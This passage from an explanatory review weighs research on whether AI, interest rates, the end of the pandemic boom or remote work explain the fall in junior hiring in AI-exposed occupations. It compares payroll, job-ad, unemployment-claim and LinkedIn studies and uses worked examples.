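Iscenko and Curto Millet use a thought experiment to explain why employment could have fallen mainly among the young even if junior and senior ads fell together. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 people to 300, a fall of 25 percent, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. The group aged 26 to 30 stays at 500 because it loses the 100 people who turn 31 but gains the 100 who turn 26.

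A smaller cut in hiring reduces the number of young workers more slowly. If employers normally hire 100 people aged 22 each year and permanently reduce this to 80, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls from 400 to 380, then 360, 340 and finally 320, where it levels off. A single cut in hiring can therefore keep reducing the number of young workers for four years. The number of 26-to-30-year-olds starts to fall only in the fifth year.

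This explains why young workers lose more than older workers, but not why they lose more in exposed jobs. To explain that, either hiring must have fallen further in exposed jobs, or those jobs must depend more on people who start work at 22 or later.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the rate at which workers aged out of the youngest group didn't change meaningfully. That doesn't answer the objection, because the rate doesn't change in the thought experiment either. Their better reply is that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds.

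Young people also tend to suffer more in any slowdown. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) points out that young people depend on new vacancies, while people who already have jobs can keep them. Since April 2023, the share of young adults in work has fallen relative to that of people in their prime working years.

### Are exposed jobs more sensitive to interest rates?

Higher interest rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this hits exposed jobs hardest because more of them are in industries that are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

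They also note that ads for exposed jobs fell more than ads for other jobs in early 2020, when generative AI couldn't have been the cause. But that fall came at the start of the pandemic rather than during a rise in interest rates. In ADP's payroll data, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose at the time relative to other jobs, so a steeper fall in ads doesn't necessarily mean a steeper fall in employment.

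The ADP researchers tested the interest-rate explanation using Zens, Böck and Zörner's estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they report that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. In the August 2026 version of the ADP study, adjusting for this sensitivity narrowed the gap for 22-to-25-year-olds only from 17.9 to 17.8 points.

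That result is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity estimates may not capture how the 2022 interest-rate increases affected software companies and consultancies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods. The estimates also cover workers of all ages, and young workers may respond differently.

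Another objection came from a commenter on the web version of Iscenko and Curto Millet's article, who had worked on the UK study of exposed firms. The commenter argued that interest rates affect firms, so comparing different jobs within the same firm should remove their effect. The comparison does this only if a firm under pressure cuts all its jobs by the same percentage. A firm that stops recruiting trainees but keeps replacing experienced staff would still show a gap between the two groups.

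### Unemployment claims and graduates' first jobs

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, by Frank and colleagues, examines the timing of the decline with three other sources: US unemployment-insurance records from 2015 to October 2025, 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles from Revelio Labs, and about 3 million university course syllabi. A gift from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute helped fund the research.

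For each state and month, the researchers estimated the risk that a worker in a broad occupational group was claiming unemployment benefits. They multiplied one week's claimants by four to approximate a month's total, then divided that total by the sum of itself and the number of people employed. With 1,000 claimants in the week and 100,000 people employed, the risk is 4,000 / 104,000, or 3.8 percent. This method probably overstates the level of risk, because many people claim for several weeks in a row, but the overstatement matters less for trends.

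The risk is normally lower in exposed occupations. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, and in some quarters from 2023 to 2025 it disappeared. In the most exposed groups, the risk rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. The rise also affected legal and office staff, so GitHub's Copilot, which became publicly available in June 2022, can't explain it.

Risk was unusually low in 2022, so comparisons with that year make the later rise look large. The study's figures also allow a comparison with the years before the pandemic:

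| Occupational group, from most to least exposed | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 | Change from 2015–19 to 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | +19% |
| Office and administrative support | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | −3% |
| Business and finance | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% | −15% |
| Production | 6.9% | 4.2% | 5.3% | −22% |
| Construction | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% | −25% |

In most groups, the risk in 2023–25 was still below its pre-pandemic level, which doesn't look like mass layoffs caused by AI. But it had fallen much less in office work than in construction, and it had risen in computing. These AI-exposed jobs were therefore worse off relative to construction than before the pandemic. The pattern isn't uniform, since the risk fell by only 9 percent in food service, which has little exposure to AI.

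Frank and colleagues then tested whether interest rates could account for the timing. When they ignored rates, exposed occupations seemed to have a large extra rise in unemployment risk after ChatGPT, but the extra rise was no longer significant once they let the effect of rates vary with AI exposure. Ignoring interest rates can therefore easily produce a false effect of AI. The test doesn't prove that rates were the cause, because the data contain only one steep rise in rates. Anything else that hurt exposed jobs from 2022 and then levelled off would fit the data almost as well.

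Unemployment claims miss most people looking for a first job, so the researchers also used LinkedIn profiles to compare graduating classes. Suppose the class of 2021 accounts for 10 percent of all first jobs started in a month, but only 9 percent of those in the most exposed tenth of occupations. Its shortfall is then 10 percent. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than those of 2013 to 2020, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT was released. In the least exposed tenth, the difference was not significant. However, recent classes also fell short in well-paid jobs, which suggests a problem for graduates more generally. Neither shortfall changed sharply when ChatGPT was released.

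The syllabi show how much of a graduate's course covered tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of these tasks found their first jobs slightly faster, though we might expect them to take longer if AI had made their skills redundant. But this is weak evidence about the value of the skills themselves, because the most recent syllabi are from 2017 and more capable students may have chosen these courses.

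The study can't rule out an effect of AI in particular places. In a few states, including California and Washington, the risk for computing staff rose after ChatGPT's release. Both have large technology industries, which were adopting AI early but also reversing their pandemic hiring.

A change in US tax law is another possible cause. From the 2022 tax year, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers would owe tax on most of that million in the first year, despite making no profit. Frank and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis. The gap in ADP's data remains after excluding technology firms or computing jobs, so the tax change is unlikely to explain most of it.

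### Sweden's seven-month gap

Sweden's central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used this gap to separate the two possible causes. They analysed 4.6 million ads published between January 2020 and February 2026 on Platsbanken, Sweden's largest recruitment site. They estimated how much further ads fell in the most exposed quarter of occupations than in the rest, first after the rate rise and then after ChatGPT:

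| Exposure score | Extra fall after the rate rise | Further extra fall after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 12% | 6% (not significant) |
| Eloundou and colleagues' beta score | 2% (not significant) | 9% |

In the Swedish ads, most of the relative decline came before ChatGPT when the researchers used their own exposure score, but after it when they used the ADP study's score, even though the two scores put 85 percent of occupations in the same quartile. When the researchers allowed exposed occupations to follow their own long-term trend, none of the four estimates was statistically significant. The ads therefore don't establish when the decline happened.

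It is also unclear whether interest rates caused the 12 percent fall. Lodefalk and colleagues found that an occupation's AI exposure was unrelated to how much its ads fell in the months just after the rate rise. The 12 percent figure compares the period after the rise with the whole period from 2020 until the rise, so it may partly reflect changes before April 2022.

The Swedish employment records suggest that the decline started later. The relative fall in employment for 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed jobs averaged about 1 percent over the period after ChatGPT's release, but reached 5.5 percent by early 2025. When the researchers treated July 2022 as the release date, they found little change until the end of 2023, then a sharp fall.

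The source for people's occupations ends in 2023, which could explain part of that acceleration. Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that missing occupation data contribute to the steeper fall in their employment chart, but they think the problem is limited because only 13 percent of young people who entered the data in 2023 worked in the most exposed quarter of occupations.

### After the pandemic boom

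For firms with records since 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Compared with its average in 2018 and 2019, the relative position of exposed jobs was:

| Date | Difference |
|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | +13 points |
| November 2022 | About 0 |
| June 2026 | About −17 points |

The total fall since mid-2020 is about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic boom, when office jobs held up better than in-person work. The other 17 were a fall below the level before the boom. The study measures its headline figure of 19 percent from November 2022, so that figure excludes the first 13 points.

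Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal after the pandemic boom should have ended in late 2022, but the fall continued for more than three years. This is a good argument that the boom isn't the whole explanation. But the fall didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release. Exposed jobs lost 13 points in the 29 or so months before it (5.4 points a year) and 17 points in the 43 months after it (4.7 a year). Either a new cause, which could be AI, took over at about the time the return to normal ended, or the same cause has been at work since before ChatGPT's release and so can't be ChatGPT.

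The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall, which is evidence against rates as the explanation. However, a lasting cut in hiring can shrink the youngest group for four years, as in the example above, so some of the widening could be a delayed effect of cuts made in 2022. If hiring stayed at its new level, this effect should have mostly ended by 2026. If the gap keeps widening in 2027, it would be much harder to attribute that to the 2022 cuts.

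The two sides also use different data, job ads and payroll records. Ads are better for dating the start of a hiring slowdown, but they don't record the age of the people hired. Payroll data record age, but employment falls gradually after firms cut hiring, so a fall in early 2023 may result from decisions made in 2022. Neither source shows why a firm hired fewer people.

### Could firms have reacted to AI so early?

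ChatGPT didn't exist in spring 2022, so it could hardly have caused firms to cut hiring then. The first half of 2023 is harder to judge. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that almost half the fall the ADP study found in employment among young software and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies couldn't build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and OpenAI didn't launch a version with security assurances for large companies until August. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

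Firms can cut hiring in anticipation of AI, before they install it. But Frank and colleagues cite an experiment by Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar that casts doubt on whether they do. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but they didn't change their hiring plans accordingly. Some firms may still have reacted differently in the excitement of early 2023.

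An effect from 2024 onwards is more plausible. Raymond and Dillon found that companies were advertising 14 percent fewer technical jobs a year after a contract review that gave them a chance to add Copilot. The business version of Copilot came out shortly after ChatGPT, so this drop came at the end of 2023 at the earliest. In their February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that, after adjusting for changes at each firm, the fall in young people's employment became significant only in 2024. They accepted that the earlier decline was at least partly due to other causes. Their within-firm estimate has since become smaller and less certain, so 2024 is only a rough date for when an effect of AI might have begun.

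## Is remote work a better explanation than AI?

Remote work probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring, but it isn't clear that it explains more than AI does. The two affect nearly the same occupations, so their effects are hard to separate. Profile data and job ads point to remote work, while payroll records point to AI.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the main case for remote work as the explanation. It uses 243 million hires from Revelio Labs' profile data and 407 million Lightcast job ads from the US, UK, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. In 2019, about two-thirds of hires in each country were junior. By 2025, that share had fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points in all four countries. Between 2017–19 and 2023–25, entry-level hires fell by 14 to 29 percent, while senior hires rose by 5 to 21 percent.

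### Why remote work could reduce junior hiring

New recruits take up the time of experienced staff. Firms accept this cost partly because some recruits later become experienced staff themselves. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work makes supervision more expensive and slows learning. In their model, the value of a junior worker to the firm is

*V* = (*m* − *w* − *c* + *p* × *S*) / (*r* + *p* + *q*).

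Here *m* is the yearly value of the junior's work, *w* is pay, and *c* is the cost of senior time spent on supervision. *S* is the value of a senior worker to the firm, *p* is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, *q* is the rate at which they leave, and *r* is the interest rate.

Suppose a junior produces $80,000 of work a year, earns $60,000 and needs $8,000 of supervision. A senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Each year, a third of juniors become seniors and 15 percent leave. The junior is then worth about $85,000 to the firm. If remote work doubles the cost of supervision and lowers the share of juniors promoted each year from a third to a quarter, that value drops to about $64,000. Firms in the model hire juniors in proportion to this value, so they would hire 24 percent fewer.

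A study of software engineers at a large US company provides some direct evidence that juniors learn less when they work away from their teammates. The economist David Deming describes it in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Engineers who sat near their teammates received more comments on their code, and most of these were from seniors to juniors. Senior engineers wrote more code at home because they spent less time mentoring. This shows that remote work can make training harder, but not that firms hired fewer juniors as a result.

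The timing only partly fits the remote work explanation. Deming points out that the junior share of hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Remote work rose from 5 percent of US workdays in 2019 to over 60 percent during the pandemic, and was still at 25 percent in May 2026. But the share of ads that offer remote work has been broadly stable since 2022, while the estimated effect of remote work on junior hiring was still growing in 2025. A one-off change in working habits should lower the junior share of hires to a new level and leave it there. Lambert and Schindler suggest that the effect was delayed because emergency remote arrangements became permanent only in 2022 and 2023.

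### Two causes that affect the same jobs

Lambert and Schindler measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its ads in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work. For exposure to AI, they used the score from Eloundou and colleagues. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 across 683 occupations. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

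The first analysis tested remote work and AI exposure separately. An occupation such as financial analyst is about two standard deviations more exposed to remote work than one such as carpenter. By 2025, a difference of this size in either remote work or AI exposure predicted an extra fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires, equivalent to one hire in 20 going to a senior instead of a junior. It also predicted an extra fall of about 3 percentage points in the share of ads asking for three years' experience or less.

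They then put both causes into the same regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other fixed. The table gives the change from 2017–19 to 2023–25, in percentage points, for one standard deviation of exposure:

| | Remote work alone | Remote work, adjusted for AI | AI alone | AI, adjusted for remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by occupation and state | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 (not significant) |
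| Junior share of hires, by firm | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 (not significant) |
| Share of ads asking for up to three years, by occupation and state | −1.06 | −1.24 | −0.56 | +0.27 |
| Share of ads asking for up to three years, by firm | −1.10 | −1.15 | −0.80 | +0.06 (not significant) |

Remote work keeps most or all of its effect, while the effect of AI shrinks towards zero or changes sign. However, the AI estimates for hires are imprecise. One is −0.41, with a margin of error from about −1.1 to +0.3, so a sizeable effect is still possible.

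Neither remote work nor AI explains the whole fall in the junior share, because these figures only compare occupations with each other. Suppose the share fell by 10 points in the average occupation, with a gap of 5 points between financial analysts and carpenters. It would then have fallen by 12.5 points for financial analysts and 7.5 for carpenters, who can't work from home and have little use for a chatbot. Something else must have lowered the share in both. The ageing of LinkedIn's users could be one cause, since it would make new hires look more senior in every occupation.

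### How one cause can take the other's effect

Suppose we compare 100 occupations, of which 80 rank the same way on both measures:

| Number of occupations | Remote work | AI score | Change in junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Common | High | −5 points |
| 10 | Common | Low | −5 points |
| 10 | Rare | High | 0 |
| 40 | Rare | Low | 0 |

The junior share fell by an average of 4 points in the 50 occupations with high AI scores and 1 point in the other 50, so AI seems to have an effect of 3 points if we ignore remote work. But among occupations where remote work is common, the share fell by 5 points whether the AI score was high or low. Once we hold remote work fixed, AI's effect is zero. This conclusion depends entirely on the 20 occupations that have a high AI score but little remote work, or the reverse.

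The same table could also appear if AI were the only cause. Suppose AI affects all 50 occupations in which remote work is common and no others, but the AI score misses 10 of them, perhaps including lawyers, and wrongly includes 10 others, perhaps including receptionists. The regression would still attribute the whole effect to remote work, because remote work would be a better guide than the AI score to which occupations AI affects.

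Measurement error is a serious concern because the remote-work measure records what employers offered, while the AI score is a judgement about what AI could do.

Lambert and Schindler tested whether errors in the AI score could make remote work look like the cause when it was really AI. They simulated data in which AI was the only cause, then added random error to the AI score. When half the variation in the score was error, the regression on average split the effect about equally between AI and remote work. Only 7 percent of 500 runs wrongly attributed nearly all the effect to remote work, which they defined as an effect at least three times AI's, with only remote work's statistically significant. They concluded that the AI score would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result.

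The simulation probably understates the risk. Adding error to the AI score also reduced its correlation with remote work from about 0.67, the figure for the data in the regression, to about 0.47. But the real score, with whatever errors it contains, still has a correlation of 0.67. If AI is the only cause, the remote-work measure is exact and the errors in the AI score are random, then

remote work's estimate / AI's estimate = *r* × (1 − *R*) / (*R* − *r*²),

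where *r* is the observed correlation and *R* is the share of the score's variation that reflects AI's real effect. With *r* at 0.67 and *R* at 0.54, the ratio is about 3.4. That is close to the actual ratio for hires, 1.42 to 0.41. A score that was a little under half error could therefore produce their result for hires even if remote work had no effect.

Nobody knows how accurate the score is. Errors in the remote-work measure would also have the opposite effect and overstate AI's effect. The results for ads are harder to explain by measurement error, because random error can shrink AI's estimated effect but can't turn it from negative to positive.

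### Further tests

Lambert and Schindler found that remote work's effect hardly changed when they adjusted for AI more flexibly, by dividing occupations into up to ten groups by AI score. When they adjusted for remote work instead, dividing occupations into a more remote and a less remote half was enough to make AI's effect insignificant. The results for hires were similar in all four countries, although AI also had a significant effect in the UK in the comparison by occupation. In UK job ads, neither remote work nor AI had a significant effect.

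Two of their other tests support the remote-work explanation less than they first appear to. When they replaced their remote-work measure with a cruder one, which records only whether a job can be done from home, AI had a significant effect in four of six comparisons of junior hires. Remote work had a significant effect in all six, but AI's effect was larger in two. We would expect this pattern if part of the effect of the less accurately measured cause is attributed to the better-measured one.

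They also repeated the analysis, leaving out one broad group of occupations at a time. Without office and administrative support, AI's effect in the comparison by firm more than doubled, from −0.45 to −1.03, and became statistically significant. Remote work's effect fell to −1.14. The finding that AI doesn't matter therefore depends heavily on clerical jobs, which LinkedIn profiles cover poorly.

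One attempt to correct for errors in the AI scores used three scores to check each other. The effect of remote work remained in five of six cases. But the correction assumes that the scores measure the same thing with independent random errors, and the results were inconsistent with that assumption.

### Firms that offered remote work

Exposure to remote work doesn't always mean working remotely, so Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had advertised at least one remote or hybrid job in an occupational group in 2021 or 2022 with firms that hadn't. They matched the firms on exposure to both remote work and AI. The junior share of hires later fell by 1.2 percentage points more where firms had offered remote work. The difference was 0.9 points after further adjusting for both kinds of exposure.

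This is better evidence than exposure scores, but it doesn't separate the effects of remote work and AI. There was no equivalent measure of which firms had adopted AI, and firms that adopted remote work were also more likely to adopt AI later. Schubert estimates that a 10-percentage-point increase in a firm's remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of its ads mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024 by 0.4 points. AI could therefore have caused part of the 1.2-point fall.

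A comparison between states gave a weaker result. Where an occupation's employers offered more remote work, the junior share of hires fell by 2.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in remote work. But the effect dropped to almost zero after adjusting for how common remote work was in the occupation as a whole. Within the same occupation, the junior share fell about as much in states with less remote work as in states with more. For job ads, about half the effect remained after the adjustment.

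Lambert and Schindler state that their findings concern only the relative hiring of juniors and seniors up to 2025 and don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market. If AI reduced junior and senior hiring by the same percentage, the junior share wouldn't change. The abstract of their September 2026 version makes this limit clearer by referring to the "relative decline" in early-career hiring. Lambert and Schindler also don't dispute studies that measure AI without occupational scores, such as Raymond and Dillon's comparison of companies by contract date. Remote work can't easily explain that study's result, because the companies had set those dates before Copilot existed.

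### The same method with payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in August 2026 by adding remote work to their comparison of employment among 22-to-25-year-olds. When they used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations narrowed only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also looked at occupations that people can't do from home, and found slower growth in those more exposed to AI, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists.

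They then followed Lambert and Schindler's method for occupations and states as closely as they could, using hires in ADP's payroll records. The result was almost the reverse. Changes in the junior share of hires since 2019, in points per standard deviation of exposure, were:

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | −0.43 | −0.48 | −1.06 |
| Remote work alone | −0.15 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.32 (not significant) |
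| AI, adjusted for remote work | −0.59 | −0.64 | −1.52 |
| Remote work, adjusted for AI | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.59 (weakly significant) |

AI exposure predicts a lower junior share of hires whether or not the regression includes remote work. The positive figure for remote work doesn't mean that working from home helps juniors, because when two causes overlap this much, a regression often exaggerates the effect of one and pushes the estimate for the other in the opposite direction.

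The 1.52-point fall is probably an overestimate, because 2019 was an unusual year. Relative to other jobs, the junior share in exposed jobs was 0.59 points lower in 2018 than in 2019. Measured from 2018, the fall by 2025 is 0.93 points, nearly all of it after 2022. With only two years of data from before the pandemic, it is hard to tell which starting point is more normal.

### Profiles or payroll, seniority or age?

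In an appendix, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the opposite results to differences between the samples. In a footnote to the main paper, they suggest another possible cause, which is that Lambert and Schindler identify juniors by the seniority that Revelio Labs assigns, while the ADP replication uses age. Lambert and Schindler's results for the US alone were close to their overall results, so the number of countries doesn't explain the difference.

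The choice of data could matter because payroll records and profiles miss different people. But errors in profiles can't explain everything, because Lambert and Schindler found the same pattern in job ads. The ads are also incomplete, as more than half of those in the US and about 80 percent in Australia don't state how much experience the employer requires. To correct for this, they gave extra weight to the kinds of ads that rarely state it, but this works only if the missing requirements resemble the stated ones.

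The definition of "junior" could matter even more, especially in clerical work. Suppose a company hires 40 receptionists a year. Revelio classes 38 of them as junior, and 20 are under 26. AI then takes over some of the work, and the company hires only 20 receptionists, of whom 19 are classed as junior and six are under 26. The junior share is still 95 percent by seniority, but by age it has dropped from 50 to 30 percent. The seniority measure would show no effect of AI on junior workers, although the company hires half as many of them.

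The opposite can happen with remote work. A consultancy that finds it hard to train people remotely might hire a 32-year-old with eight years' experience instead of a 30-year-old with three. Its junior share would fall when measured by seniority, but the share of hires under 26 wouldn't change. Both results could therefore be right if remote work mainly reduces the hiring of inexperienced people of any age and AI mainly reduces the hiring of young people.

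To find out, researchers could use both definitions in both datasets, for the same US firms and years:

| | Junior by assigned seniority | Junior by age |
|---|---|---|
| Profile data | Remote work predicts the fall | Not yet tested |
| Payroll data | Not yet tested | AI predicts the fall |

Researchers could test why the results disagree by defining juniors by age in the profile data. If exposure to AI also predicted the fall there, the definition of "junior" would explain the disagreement. If remote work still predicted the fall, differences between the datasets would explain it. Researchers might also be able to use ADP's job titles to assign seniority in the payroll records, though many titles are missing.

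This would explain why the studies disagree, but it wouldn't show which cause reduced junior hiring. To find that out, researchers would need to know when each firm adopted AI and when it adopted remote work, and enough firms would need to have adopted only one of the two.

### Evidence from graduates' unemployment

A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also favours remote work as the explanation. The study found that remote work was the key driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates, according to Associated Press' *Young and unemployed?* (2026). Deming reports the study's estimate that remote work can explain 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment from before the pandemic to after it. The study compares occupations by whether people can do them remotely, so the overlap between remote-capable jobs and AI-exposed jobs is a problem here too.

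Newer figures suggest that both explanations are incomplete. Tedeschi (2026), in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, reported in November that 88 percent of US graduates aged 22 to 26 had jobs in September 2026, down a full percentage point from three years earlier. He sees growing evidence that remote work plays a meaningful role. But since the end of 2019, the employment rate has fallen slightly more among young people without degrees than among graduates. Those without degrees are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, and probably also less likely to work in jobs that can be done from home, because the two groups of jobs overlap so much. According to a review of the research in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), also from November, it is still unresolved how far AI reduces demand for junior workers.

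### First remote work, then AI

Deming argues that remote work and AI reduced junior hiring in sequence. Entry-level office jobs used to combine routine work with an apprenticeship. Firms treated the training as an investment because trainees would later become senior staff. Remote work made that training harder. It also let firms hire experienced people who lived far away, so they had less reason to train their own. AI then gave firms a cheap way to do the routine work, which removed much of their remaining reason to hire juniors.

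Remote work may also have made AI easier to use. Staff who could no longer talk in person put their work into tickets, shared documents and chat messages, which software can read. Deming compares this to shipping containers, which standardised cargo so that machines could move it.

Schubert's result supports the link between remote work and AI adoption. To get closer to cause and effect, he compared firms under more and less pressure to offer remote work, based on whether competitors for the same workers offered it. The effect is fairly small, however, and he measured job ads that mention AI, not how much work AI does.

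If Deming is right, asking which cause matters more can be misleading. Suppose remote work lowers a firm's junior share of hires by 5 percentage points, 3 because training is harder and 2 because remote work leads the firm to adopt AI. A study that measures remote work well and AI badly would attribute the whole fall to remote work, although the fall would have been only 3 points without AI.

However, Lambert and Schindler's data don't show remote work and AI reinforcing each other's effects. If they had, junior hiring in occupations highly exposed to both should have fallen by more than the sum of the separate effects. In one of four comparisons it fell by less than the sum, and in the other three there was no significant difference. But exposure scores may be too crude to detect such an effect, and the data end in 2025, before many firms had adopted AI agents.

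Firms that have ordered staff back to the office could provide a better test. If remote work is the main cause, their junior hiring should recover. But Schubert found that earlier remote hiring increased AI adoption more at firms with such orders than at others, so researchers would also have to account for AI's effect on junior hiring at these firms.
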